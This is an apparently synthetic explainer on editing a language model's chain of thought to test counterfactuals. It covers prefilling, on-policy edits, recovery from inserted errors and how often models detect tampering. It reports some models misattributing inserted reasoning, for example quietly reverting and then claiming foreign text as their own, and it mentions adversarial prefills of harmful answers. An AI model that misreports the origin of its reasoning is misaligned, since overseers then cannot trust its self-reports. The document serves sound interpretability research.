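# Counterfactual Edits to a Language Model's Reasoning: Keeping Them Close to What the Model Would Write

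## What it means to edit a model's reasoning and ask what would have happened

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Researchers want to know whether the model would have given the same answer without a particular step in the trace, such as a calculation, a plan or an expression of doubt. One way to find out is to change the step and let the model continue from there. But if the model would never have written the new sentence, the experiment may measure how the model handles strange text and reveal little about the step.

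People also edit traces for practical reasons. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) mentions steering a model away from unsafe output and compressing its reasoning to save computation. Editing for an experiment is much harder than editing to steer a model, because the edit has to represent something the model might have done, rather than just have the intended effect.

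### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text in tokens, units of roughly a word or part of a word. At each step it takes in all the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole trace of tokens x₁ to xₙ, given a prompt q, is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

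$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The same rule gives the probability of a single sentence inside the trace, as long as each token's probability is conditioned on everything before it. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum called the sentence's surprisal, which is higher for less expected sentences. One unlikely token can make a whole sentence improbable. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.04 and a surprisal of 3.2 (in natural logarithms), and the last token accounts for 2.3 of that.

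Two settings change the probabilities before a token is drawn. Temperature, written t, raises every probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to one. If four candidate tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.91 and lowers the last to about 0.002. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, under the name nucleus sampling, to cut off the long tail of tokens that are each unlikely but together come up often enough to derail a text. The method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and gives all others a probability of zero. With p at 0.95, the first three candidates remain, since their original probabilities sum to 0.97, and the fourth is never drawn.

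These settings matter for editing because they determine what the model could have written. The sampler can rule out a sentence that has a small positive probability under the model. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes many such sentences. According to the hosting company Together AI, DeepSeek recommends 1.0 for both settings for its newer V4 Pro model, and those values leave the model's distribution unchanged.

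Experimenters insert an edit by prefilling, which means supplying the beginning of the model's own output and having the model continue from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the time of Claude 3.5, shows a question about a favourite colour and a reply that breaks off at "it would be green because", so the model has to supply the reasons for green. Early versions of DeepSeek-R1 needed a short prefill even in ordinary use. According to NVIDIA's page on a later version, users had to add the marker that opens the reasoning to make sure that the model reasoned. In an editing experiment, the prefill is longer and consists of the trace up to the edited passage, called the prefix, followed by the edited passage itself. The model then writes a new suffix, and each complete continuation is one rollout.

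Most companies that sell closed models do not support prefilled reasoning in their programming interfaces, so Napa and colleagues could not test proprietary frontier models. According to Anthropic's migration guide, the interface for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, returns an error if a developer sends back altered reasoning blocks or sets temperature or top-p to anything but the default. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, worked around the restriction by opening an imitation reasoning block in the visible answer, which is a slightly different place in the text from the model's actual reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from models with public weights, which are much easier to experiment on.

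### Comparing two outcome distributions

Take a short invented example. Pens cost 3 euros each, with 10% off any order of ten or more. Ana wants eight pens and Ben wants four. What will the pens cost? The model writes:

1. Eight and four make twelve pens, which is 36 euros at full price.
2. They can order together, so the discount applies.
3. Ten per cent of 36 is 3.60.
4. The total is 32.40 euros.

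Did sentence 2 matter? One continuation with a different sentence in its place would settle little, because sampling is random and the same prefix can lead to different answers on different runs. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue for this reason that a single trace is the wrong thing to study, and that researchers should look at the distribution of traces from which it came. What they compare is the outcome distribution: how often each final answer or action occurs over many rollouts from the same point. For a sentence Sᵢ and a replacement T, the counterfactual question sets these two side by side:

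$$P(A \mid q, S_1,\dots,S_{i-1}, S_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(A \mid q, S_1,\dots,S_{i-1}, T)$$

Here A is the final answer. An exact calculation would have to sum over every possible continuation, so researchers sample and count. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 rollouts with a sentence in place and 100 without it. Suppose someone does the same for the pens, with "But they are two customers, so neither order reaches ten" in place of sentence 2, and gets these counts:

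| Final answer | Original sentence 2 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 32.40 euros | 80 | 35 |
| 36 euros | 15 | 58 |
| Anything else | 5 | 7 |

The share of rollouts that answer with the discounted price has fallen by 45 percentage points. With 100 rollouts on each side, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so the effect is real, whereas a five-point difference could easily be chance. When there are many possible answers, it is convenient to summarize the whole shift in one number. Bogdan and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. Here, the divergence from the original distribution to the one after replacement is about 0.52.

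This comparison includes everything the model writes after the edit. If the model doubts the new sentence, rechecks the question and goes back to the discount, that recovery is part of the result. Other experiments edit one passage of a finished trace and keep the text that follows. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) does this with the reasoning of models that issue computer commands, and notes that the edit comes after the model has written its plan. Such an edit can show how the model uses a completed trace when it acts, but not how the model arrived at the plan.

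### Three demands on an edit

An edit should express the intended change, be something the model could plausibly write at that point, and leave the rest of the trace unchanged. In the pens example, it is easy to meet two of these requirements but hard to meet all three.

Suppose the intended change is that the discount does not apply. The smallest edit adds two words to sentence 2: "They can order together, so the discount does not apply." But this sentence contradicts itself, because ordering together is what earns the discount, and a competent model would hardly ever write it. Sentence 3 then calculates the discount anyway.

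An experimenter who cares most about plausibility might replace sentence 2 with a new one from the model. The model may well generate "Together they reach ten, so they get 10% off." This reads naturally and fits the following lines, but the discount still applies, so the edit tests only a change of wording.

The replacement about two customers is better because it denies the discount and is a reasonable reading of the question that the model could have reached by itself. But the trace makes no sense if the suffix, sentences 3 and 4, stays the same. If the model rewrites the suffix, only one of the four original sentences remains, which is a trace retention of 25%. Some of the lost text had to change because it depended on the discount. The new text will also differ in ways that removing the discount didn't require. For example, one rollout adds up the pens again, and another lists separate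 bills for Ana and Ben.

The ideal would be a faithful counterfactual, the trace that the model would have written if only this step had been different. It would drop the discount calculation and keep whatever did not depend on it. No one can tell from the text which words those are, so every editing method has to decide how much of the suffix to discard.

### On-policy and off-policy edits

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the preceding part of the trace, and off-policy otherwise. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A language model's policy is its distribution over next tokens. Their examples of off-policy edits are handwritten sentences, sentences from another model's trace, and sentences that the same model wrote in a different context.

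That last group is included, even though the words are the model's own, because the definition applies to a piece of text in a particular place. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) illustrate this with very short prefills in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They asked a model to describe haggis and kept the opening words of its reply, "Haggis is", which are on-policy after that request. They then put the same words after a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. If the model would have chosen another food, it is now continuing an answer it would not have begun.

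Whether a model could "plausibly" have written a replacement is open to argument, because probability is a matter of degree and the exact wording of any long sentence is improbable, even when the model wrote it. Some researchers therefore set a numerical cutoff. Others avoid the question by sampling the replacement from the model, which guarantees that the sampler could produce it, though possibly only once in several hundred attempts.

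On-policy text affects a model no differently from identical text typed by a researcher, because the model's next-token distribution depends only on the sequence of tokens in its input. If a researcher types the sentence about two customers, and the model, sampled from the same prefix, happens to produce the same tokens, everything that follows has the same distribution in both cases. The two expressions in the comparison above include the prompt, the prefix and the replacement, but not who wrote the replacement.

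A standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes its internal states at each position from the tokens up to that position. Those states are therefore the same whether the model wrote a sentence or read it, so they hold no memory of having written it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model can compare a prefill with a topic it had settled on before its first word. But the model also computes that intention from the prompt, so it would be there no matter who wrote the reply.

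The words do have to be identical down to the token. The same letters can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way, and the model also receives formatting that human readers don't see. Wang and colleagues found such formatting when they asked models whether earlier messages were their own. Evaluation software had left hidden tags in messages written by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages came from elsewhere, and its judgements changed substantially once the researchers removed them. The other cues they identified, such as an unfamiliar style or a preference the model does not usually express, are also properties of the text.

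So if sampled and handwritten insertions have different effects, as Macar and colleagues found, the difference must come from their wording and position. This makes such comparisons hard to interpret. A procedure that samples until the model expresses doubt will succeed most easily at points where the model was already likely to express it. The sentences it collects may also be more specific to the situation than a stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure". A fair comparison has to match both the meaning of the sentences and their positions.

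### The mistakes that Lanham and colleagues inserted

Later work started from the tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study done mostly at Anthropic. The group wanted to know whether stated reasoning is post-hoc, meaning that the model produces it after the conclusion is fixed. Such reasoning would look like an explanation but have no influence on the answer. They sampled 100 reasoning traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks.

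In one test, the researchers cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. If the answer after one sentence already matches the final one, the remaining sentences probably did not decide it. In another test, a second language model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, the researchers discarded everything after it, and the original model continued from there. One question states that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The altered sentence changed the 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of the correct 7.2% it had found before, found that this was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

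How much the model relied on its reasoning varied widely by task. In the truncation tests, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three of the tasks, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. Because the two interventions are quite different, their agreement is fair evidence that the ranking reflects real differences between the tasks.

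The model that wrote the mistakes had not gone through the tested model's assistant training. Lanham and colleagues judged by reading that at least 80% of the mistakes were plausible, but that does not show how probable they were under the tested model. Some may have been on-policy by luck. Inserting errors also conflicts with staying on-policy, because a model that rarely gets a sum wrong gives wrong sums a low probability, and this probability falls as the model improves.

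Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer after an inserted error as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also uses inserted errors, separates three continuations. In one example, a trace correctly says that a girl with five apples buys three more and has eight, and the experimenters change this to say that she buys seven more and has twelve. The model may carry the error through and answer twelve, answer eight without mentioning the error, or point out that the problem says three, correct the sum and answer eight. A count of changed answers treats the last two alike, although a model that corrects the error has plainly processed the step.

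Newer models have many more chances to make such corrections. The reasoning traces studied by Lanham and colleagues averaged four sentences, while those studied by Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144 and included remarks that prompt the model to recheck earlier conclusions. Macar and colleagues therefore argue that off-policy edits can understate or distort a step's influence, because the model corrects the unfamiliar text or ignores it.

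Truncation avoids part of the problem because it adds no sentence that the model didn't write. *LIFT* (2025) checks its own edits with a version of truncation, measuring how far the log-probability of the answer falls when a step and everything after it are removed. But truncation forces the model to answer when it would have kept reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues point out that if the model reliably produces some necessary sentence late in the trace, forced answers will be poor at every earlier point, and the earlier steps that led to that sentence will seem unimportant.

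Text edits can also make reasoning look more influential than it is. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared text edits with direct changes to a model's internal activations and found that the text edits overstated the influence of the stated steps in every condition. The models were small and the task was a synthetic look-up, so the result may not apply to long mathematical traces. The paper also acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because an edited sentence is visible to the model in its context, while a change to its activations leaves the text as it was.

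## How models react to reasoning they would not have written

Suppose an experimenter changes the first line of the pens trace to "Eight and four make thirteen pens, which is 39 euros at full price." A competent model would almost never make that mistake, so the line is off-policy. The model might then correct the sum ("Wait, eight and four is twelve"). It might take ten per cent of 36 without comment, as if the line had been right. Or it might conclude that someone else wrote the line.

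Any of these reactions can spoil the experiment. If the model corrects or ignores the error, the answer stays at 32.40 euros, which hides the step's influence. If the model detects possible tampering, that alone may change its answer. Recognition is the hardest reaction to observe, because a model can abandon a foreign passage without comment, or follow it and describe it as foreign only when asked.

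### How often models recover

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the largest test of recovery in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They used nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and kept only problems that all nine had solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each model's trace after about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length, altered what remained in one of seven ways, and had the same model generate eight continuations. Most of the alterations affected only the last remaining step. The table shows how each alteration changed the length of the trace, excluding inserted text, for one of the largest models and for the smallest.

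| Alteration | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Another model adds a correct step | +8% | +14% |
| Another model paraphrases the whole trace so far | −44% | −37% |
| Random characters make up a third of the step | +6% | +111% |
| A Wikipedia paragraph replaces the step | +167% | +665% |
| Another model adds a wrong step | +16% | +32% |
| Another model adds a false mathematical fact | +18% | +66% |
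| The opening of an unrelated trace replaces the step | +35% | +146% |

Von Recum and colleagues counted a model as having recovered on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer. Most models recovered almost every time, whatever the alteration. Larger models recovered more often than smaller ones, and recovery was less common after early alterations than late ones. The two strongest models, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B, stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. The models could already solve all of these problems, so recovery may be less common on problems at the edge of a model's ability.

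The ability to recover depends mainly on the model that continues the trace. When QwQ-32B continued altered traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered on 97.1% of problems, compared with 99.3% for its own traces. The small model recovered on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces and on 65.3% when it continued its own. Since a prefix written entirely by another model lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy by about two percentage points, final answers are a poor way to tell whether a model has read text it would not have written.

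A language model classified the twenty sentences after each alteration by whether they expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after an alteration, most of all after noise and errors, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Models sometimes expressed doubt even when the added text was correct. After another model had added a correct step about a two-digit number, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct", worked through an example and moved on. An edit can therefore add checking that the original trace did not contain, even if the inserted sentence is true.

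Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten text kept the meaning, which the researchers checked by hand on 100 traces, but it lost many of the hesitations. Only 6.8% of its sentences expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same more confident tone, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. Of the seven alterations, this supposedly harmless one caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. It shortened the traces of seven models by 22 to 62% and more than tripled the length of the other two models' traces. One of those two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also wrote about five times as much after a harmless continuation, so its figures probably reflect something other than paraphrasing.

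An edit meant to change only the content of a step can also change how confident it sounds. Replacing "Hmm, maybe they can order together?" with "They are two customers" changes the claim but also removes the hesitation, which can affect how carefully the model works from then on. Adding the single word "Wait" to the end of an unrelated opening inserted early in a logic trace raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points on average, though after an early wrong step it added less than one point.

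### Distraction, guidance and altered results

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2026) reports much lower recovery rates. Li and Goyal ran two tests on 15 open-weight models, again with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the recoverability test, they took a question the model could solve, kept between 0 and 80% of its trace, and appended the first fifth of a trace the same model had written for a different question. The model then had to return to the original question and solve it. Average accuracy fell to 74.9% on mathematics questions that every model normally solved eight times out of eight, and to 59.1% in coding.

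The strongest models were not the best at recovering. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. Training seems to matter more than size. In controlled experiments, Li and Goyal found that a model trained on traces from a teacher that recovers poorly also recovers poorly, even if every trace is correct. Reinforcement learning improved recovery where further training on examples no longer helped.

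These models struggled, whereas those tested by von Recum and colleagues mostly recovered from an unrelated opening. That opening was a single step, while Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a trace, which gives the model much more text about the wrong problem. Li and Goyal's distraction was also in the model's own words. QwQ-32B, which was tested in both studies, stayed near the ceiling in von Recum and colleagues' study but reached 79.7% in Li and Goyal's. The studies scored recovery differently and do not separate length from style, so either could explain the gap. But the result shows that text in a model's own style can badly disrupt its reasoning when it comes from another context, which is why Macar and colleagues count such text as off-policy.

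The guidability test measures whether a model can use good reasoning that it did not produce. Li and Goyal chose questions that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and started its reasoning with the first 20 to 80% of a trace from a stronger model. No model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics questions shared by all the models in this test, and models did no better with guidance from the teacher whose traces they had learned from. Coding scores reached 47.3%, but most of the guiding passages for coding already contained the answer. So if an experimenter inserts a useful idea and the answers do not improve, the idea may still be relevant, but the model may be unable to build on it.

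Models can also accept an error they are able to correct. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, which it did correctly. They then changed one digit of the product in its reasoning, turning 159,973,388,714,262 into 159,973,389,714,262. Given the altered reasoning, the model redid the multiplication and reached a final addition whose terms sum to the correct product, but it wrote down the altered total.

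The researchers scored how far a model adopted altered digits in its reasoning, from 0.5 when it kept the correct digits to 1 when it adopted all the altered ones. On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.00. Telling the model that its earlier thinking might be wrong lowered the score to 0.83, and telling it that the thinking was wrong had the same effect. The score fell to 0.50 only when the researchers prefilled the reply with a sentence in which the model rejected its earlier thinking. In the arithmetic tasks, models were generally better at resisting the edits when more digits were altered. This fits the idea that a model corrects an error only if it is conspicuous enough. If so, two versions of the same edit could produce opposite results.

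DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped reasoning and gave no answer, which Cui and colleagues call "thinking stopped". An experiment has to include these rollouts in its results, because dropping them would bias the comparison. The evidence is thin, however, since it comes from only six word problems. The altered reasoning also appeared in the user's message, under a heading that described it as the model's previous thought, so the findings may not carry over to an edited prefix in the model's actual reasoning.

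### Whether models recognise an edit

A model restarted from an edited trace has no memory of writing the passage, but it may still detect that the edited reasoning is unlike its own. *Unreliable narrators*, an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, claims that the model cannot tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues set out to measure how often models detect such edits, an ability they call prefill awareness.

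The researchers needed questions on which a model has a stable view but no moral stake, so that a refusal to go along with harmful text would not be mistaken for recognition that the text was not its own. GPT-5 wrote a set of everyday choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

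The next step was to insert text that argued either for the option the model already preferred (same-direction tampering) or for the other option (opposite-direction tampering). The inserted text could be unfinished reasoning, about the first 25 words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply. In the main experiment, the tested model wrote these passages on request, so they were its own words but not what it would have written in reply to the question.

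The researchers then measured resistance and detection. Resistance means that the final answer moves away from the position in the inserted text. Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of its text was inserted. It had to answer immediately, without reasoning. They report detection as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of tampered cases that the model flags and the share of untampered cases that it does not flag, so guessing gives 50%.

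With opposite-direction reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 detected insertions with a balanced accuracy of 67.6% and resisted them in 48.6% of cases. It never flagged an untampered reply, so this accuracy means it caught about 35% of the insertions. The combinations were as follows, with the approximate figures calculated from the totals.

| | Moved away from the inserted reasoning | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
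| Said that text was inserted | about 24% | 11% |
| Said that the text was its own | 25% | about 40% |

In a quarter of cases, the model dropped the inserted argument and afterwards claimed the text as its own. One inserted passage leaned towards knitting a scarf over folding origami and stopped in the middle of a sentence about soft yarn. Opus 4.5 finished the sentence, closed the reasoning and chose origami. In this case it said afterwards that the text was not its own, but its answer gave no sign of this. Among the cases where the model resisted inserted reasoning, 71.5% contained a mild turn such as "actually" or "on reflection", and 34.9% returned to the usual answer without any acknowledgement.

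Across all models, types of insertion and directions, detection and resistance rates had a correlation of only 0.08, so knowing how often a model detects insertions barely helps predict how often it resists them. Within individual conversations, however, the two were related for Opus 4.5. In the table, it flagged about half of the insertions it had moved away from, but only about a fifth of those it had followed. This may be partly because the detection question came last, when the model could see that the reasoning favoured one option and the answer picked the other. When Opus 4.5 could explain its verdict, it cited such a contradiction for 16% of the insertions it detected in reasoning.

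### Style affects detection and preference affects resistance

To find out what drives detection and resistance, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted passages without changing the argument. For Opus 4.5, a foreign style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, while a conflict with its preference multiplied them by 1.7. Conflict multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of resistance by 32, while foreign style had little or no effect on them. Conflict was the main driver of resistance in all eight models, multiplying its odds by 6.5 to 32.

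The finding about style is less general. It held for the three Claude models, most strongly for Haiku 4.5, where foreign style multiplied the odds of detection by almost 23. For Gemini 3 Flash, conflict with its preference multiplied the odds by 3.7, and style had no effect. The other four models almost never detected anything, though they could react to style. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of passages rewritten in capital letters with strings of exclamation marks, but 96% of passages rewritten in the cutesy internet dialect "uwu".

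Two further experiments support the distinction between resisting inserted reasoning and detecting it. When the researchers brought back questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent, resistance rose steeply with the consistency of the model's preference, while detection stayed flat. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, where the model has stronger commitments, resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, and balanced detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to guessing. The model's continuations hardly ever treated the inserted text as someone else's. Instead, they attributed it to a leading question or described it as the model's own mistake, in one case as "overthinking".

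The most useful result for people who edit traces came when the researchers tried to make the insertions harder to spot by giving the model five of its normal replies to imitate as it wrote the passages. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning, from 35% to zero for the start of an answer, and from 9% to zero for an earlier reply. Resistance also fell, but by less.

An edit that is plausible only in style therefore solves the smaller problem. The model is less likely to flag the text as foreign, but it still tends to return to its usual answer because it would not normally take the edited position. If the model doesn't flag the edit, an experimenter might take the unchanged answer as evidence that the step was unimportant. To remove the pull towards the usual answer, an edit needs both familiar wording and content that the model might have reached from that prefix.

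Sometimes a model's return to its usual answer is its normal behaviour rather than an artefact. Suppose a model that prefers origami starts arguing for scarves once in a thousand attempts, then reverses course and chooses origami. That reversal is how the model handles such an argument. But an experimenter who inserts the argument shouldn't take the result as the effect of typical reasoning in favour of scarves, because that includes milder arguments that the model would be more likely to write and less likely to reverse.

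A model's stated reasons are also a weak guide to why it flagged a passage. Opus 4.5 cited something odd in the structure for 97% of the insertions it detected in reasoning, mainly the visible tag that opened the reasoning. But it flagged only 6% of the passages that imitated its normal replies, though these came after the same tag. The tag may have contributed, but it cannot explain why the model flagged other passages more often.

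### Tests on other models

The earliest work on this question was more reassuring. For an informal 2025 post, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, Cywiński and colleagues edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. According to Napa and colleagues' summary, the models rarely flagged the edits, but were more likely to notice those that contradicted instructions or affected a decision.

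Napa and colleagues extended the test to newer open-weight models: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B again. They altered half of the traces and asked the models to judge which ones. Without a warning that tampering was possible, the models performed at chance. With a warning, they did only slightly better, and often not significantly so. On two of the three sets of questions, the models mostly failed to notice even when the entire second half of a finished trace had been removed. They were no better at judging their own traces than those of other models, which suggests that they were looking for general oddities rather than recognizing their own reasoning.

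How well the models noticed an edit depended heavily on the kind of edit. When the researchers told the models that someone had inserted an irrelevant step and asked where, the models found it between 42.5 and 89.5% of the time. For a paraphrased or deleted step, accuracy was in the low single digits. In the detection test, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was a non sequitur about the problem, so even this slight plausibility was enough to hide the insertion.

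These results conflict less with those for Claude than they first appear to. Most of the open-weight models that Wang and colleagues tested also detected almost nothing, and Napa and colleagues suspect that the proprietary models they could not test would do better. Detection also depends heavily on how the model is asked. Opus 4.5 caught 95% of insertions in its reasoning under the most favourable form of questioning. But when Wang and colleagues replaced turns in 2,772 ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the changes unprompted, and they did so rarely.

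The wording of such a question can determine what it measures. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, prefilled ten open-weight models with the beginnings of harmful answers and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended the reply in 25.3% of cases on average. Qwen3-14B said it had intended only 12.7% of its prefilled replies, a far lower share than for its normal ones. But when the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the larger Qwen models nearly always said no, for both prefilled and normal replies.

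When Nguyen and colleagues then removed the internal direction that these models rely on to refuse harmful requests, the difference between prefilled and normal replies almost disappeared. Much of what looked like recognition of prefilled text was therefore a judgement that the content was unacceptable. The same confusion could arise with edited reasoning, since a model may deny writing a passage because of its content.

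In a typical editing experiment, the model has public weights and nobody asks it about tampering. The model then rarely writes that its reasoning may have been altered, so the more serious threats to the experiment are that it corrects the edit or returns to its original reasoning without mentioning the edit.

### When the edit changes the mechanism

A more basic objection is that an edit can change how a model reaches its answer. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Schrödinger's CoT* with additions of two three-digit numbers, which the model may be able to do without writing anything down. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 256 traces in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

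In the first experiment, researchers changed a digit in an arithmetic step in the model's reasoning and checked what the model wrote next. If 511 + 30 is changed to 611 + 30, a model that relies on the written numbers will write 641, while a model that has the result from elsewhere will write 541. Averaged over the steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished total, it copied the altered one only about half the time.

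When the researchers let the model continue freely and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand, they found that it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them. This suggests that the model ignores its written reasoning less often than it might seem. It carried the error through to a wrong answer in only 3.3%. In another 10%, it added a step that led to the right answer. For example, after the altered beginning 252 + 500, it subtracted 325 to reach the correct 427. In the remaining 13.3%, it gave the right answer even though its working led to a wrong one. Kang and colleagues regard these last two patterns as justification of an answer that the model already had, and they add that some of the open corrections could be too.

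This suggested another explanation for the first experiment. The model may normally use the written steps, and work out the answer another way only when a number seems wrong. If so, the edit itself would make the answer independent of the written steps, and the experiment would not show that the answer is independent of them when the reasoning is unedited.

To test this, Kang and colleagues intervened inside the model. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can swap in the internal state from an altered run at any one of them. For the step that adds the tens, a swap at a layer between 5 and 19 mostly led the model to follow the altered number, while earlier or later swaps mostly left the original result in place. They suggest that the early layers check the reasoning for inconsistencies, and that a change in the middle layers comes after that check but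 before the model has settled on a result.

The last experiment tested the role of attention, the mechanism by which the model draws information from earlier positions in the text. The researchers recorded attention patterns on 20 unaltered problems and forced the model to use them while it processed altered ones, so that it could not shift its attention away from a suspicious number. They report that, as they predicted, the model then relied on the altered number more often than in the first experiment. As a control, they also imposed patterns from altered problems, to check that freezing attention did not produce the effect by itself.

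The case is persuasive for this task, but it has limits. The researchers wrote the traces to a template, so even the unaltered ones were not exactly the model's own. Part of the layer result may have a simpler explanation, since a change in the late layers comes after information about the number has already passed to later positions. Forcing one problem's attention patterns onto another also puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself, which is the same objection people raise to implausible text. The direction of the distortion also varies. Text edits made the written steps look less influential here than changes in the middle layers did, but more influential in the look-up task of *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*

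Kang and colleagues conclude that it may be very hard in general to confirm how a model works when nobody is interfering with it. Their evidence bears most directly on edits that contradict the rest of the context. The line 611 + 30 conflicts with the question and with the 511 just before it, which would give the model reason to discount the line even if it had made the error itself. The remark that Ana and Ben are two customers conflicts with nothing, so it gives the model no such reason to look for another way to reach the answer.

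But this works only where the model could plausibly have written something else. The question of the discount allows such an edit, but 111 + 400 = 511 has no plausible alternative.

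## Measuring how plausible an edit is and choosing a cutoff

With an open-weight model, an experimenter can use token probabilities to check whether a plausible alternative exists and to score an edit before generating any rollouts. But each token in a sentence has its own probability, and which sentences count as plausible depends on how the experimenter combines them into one number.

### Five scores

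Let T be a proposed replacement for sentence Sᵢ, with m tokens. Let pⱼ be the probability of its j-th token given the prompt, the prefix and the earlier tokens of T. Let rⱼ be that token's rank, which is 1 if the model considers no other token more likely. The usual scores are:

$$I(T) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln p_j, \qquad \bar I(T) = \frac{I(T)}{m}, \qquad \text{perplexity}(T) = e^{\bar I(T)}$$

$$p_{\min}(T)=\min_j p_j, \qquad r_{\max}(T)=\max_j r_j, \qquad R(T,S_i)=e^{\,I(S_i)-I(T)}$$

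The first line gives the total surprisal, the mean surprisal per token, and perplexity, which expresses the mean as a number of equally likely options. The second line gives the lowest token probability, the worst token rank, and the ratio of the replacement's probability to that of the original sentence. Each score leaves out something relevant to how plausible an edit is.

| Score | What it misses |
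|---|---|
| Total surprisal | Whether a sentence is odd or merely long |
| Mean surprisal or perplexity | One very unlikely token among many likely ones |
| Lowest token probability | How unlikely all the other tokens are |
| Worst token rank | How far behind the leader a token is: second place can mean 40% or 0.1% |
| Ratio to the original | Whether the original was itself a rare sentence, which makes rare replacements look acceptable |

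Two invented sentences of twelve tokens show how much the choice matters.

| | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | eleven at 0.8, one at 0.001 | twelve at 0.4 |
| Total probability | 8.6 in 100,000 | 1.7 in 100,000 |
| Total surprisal | 9.36 | 11.00 |
| Perplexity | 2.18 | 2.50 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Result of a 5% token cutoff | rejected | accepted |

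Sentence A is about five times as probable as B and has the lower perplexity, yet it contains a token that the model would choose once in a thousand attempts. Changing one word of a natural sentence typically produces this pattern. In "Eight and four make thirteen pens", everything is predictable except "thirteen". An average is least reliable for small edits like this, because their improbability is concentrated in one place. It is even less reliable for longer sentences. If the unlikely token has fifty neighbours with probability 0.8 instead of eleven, the perplexity falls to 1.43.

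None of the five scores measures how likely the model is to express an idea. The model could deny the discount in hundreds of ways, and the total probability of a denial may be substantial even if each wording is rare. Probability can also be spread over tokens that differ little in meaning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes a position where the model's probability was spread over several tokens, but the candidates were "company" and "company's". A cutoff on similarity of meaning can catch such cases, but probability alone cannot.

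### How strict a cutoff is

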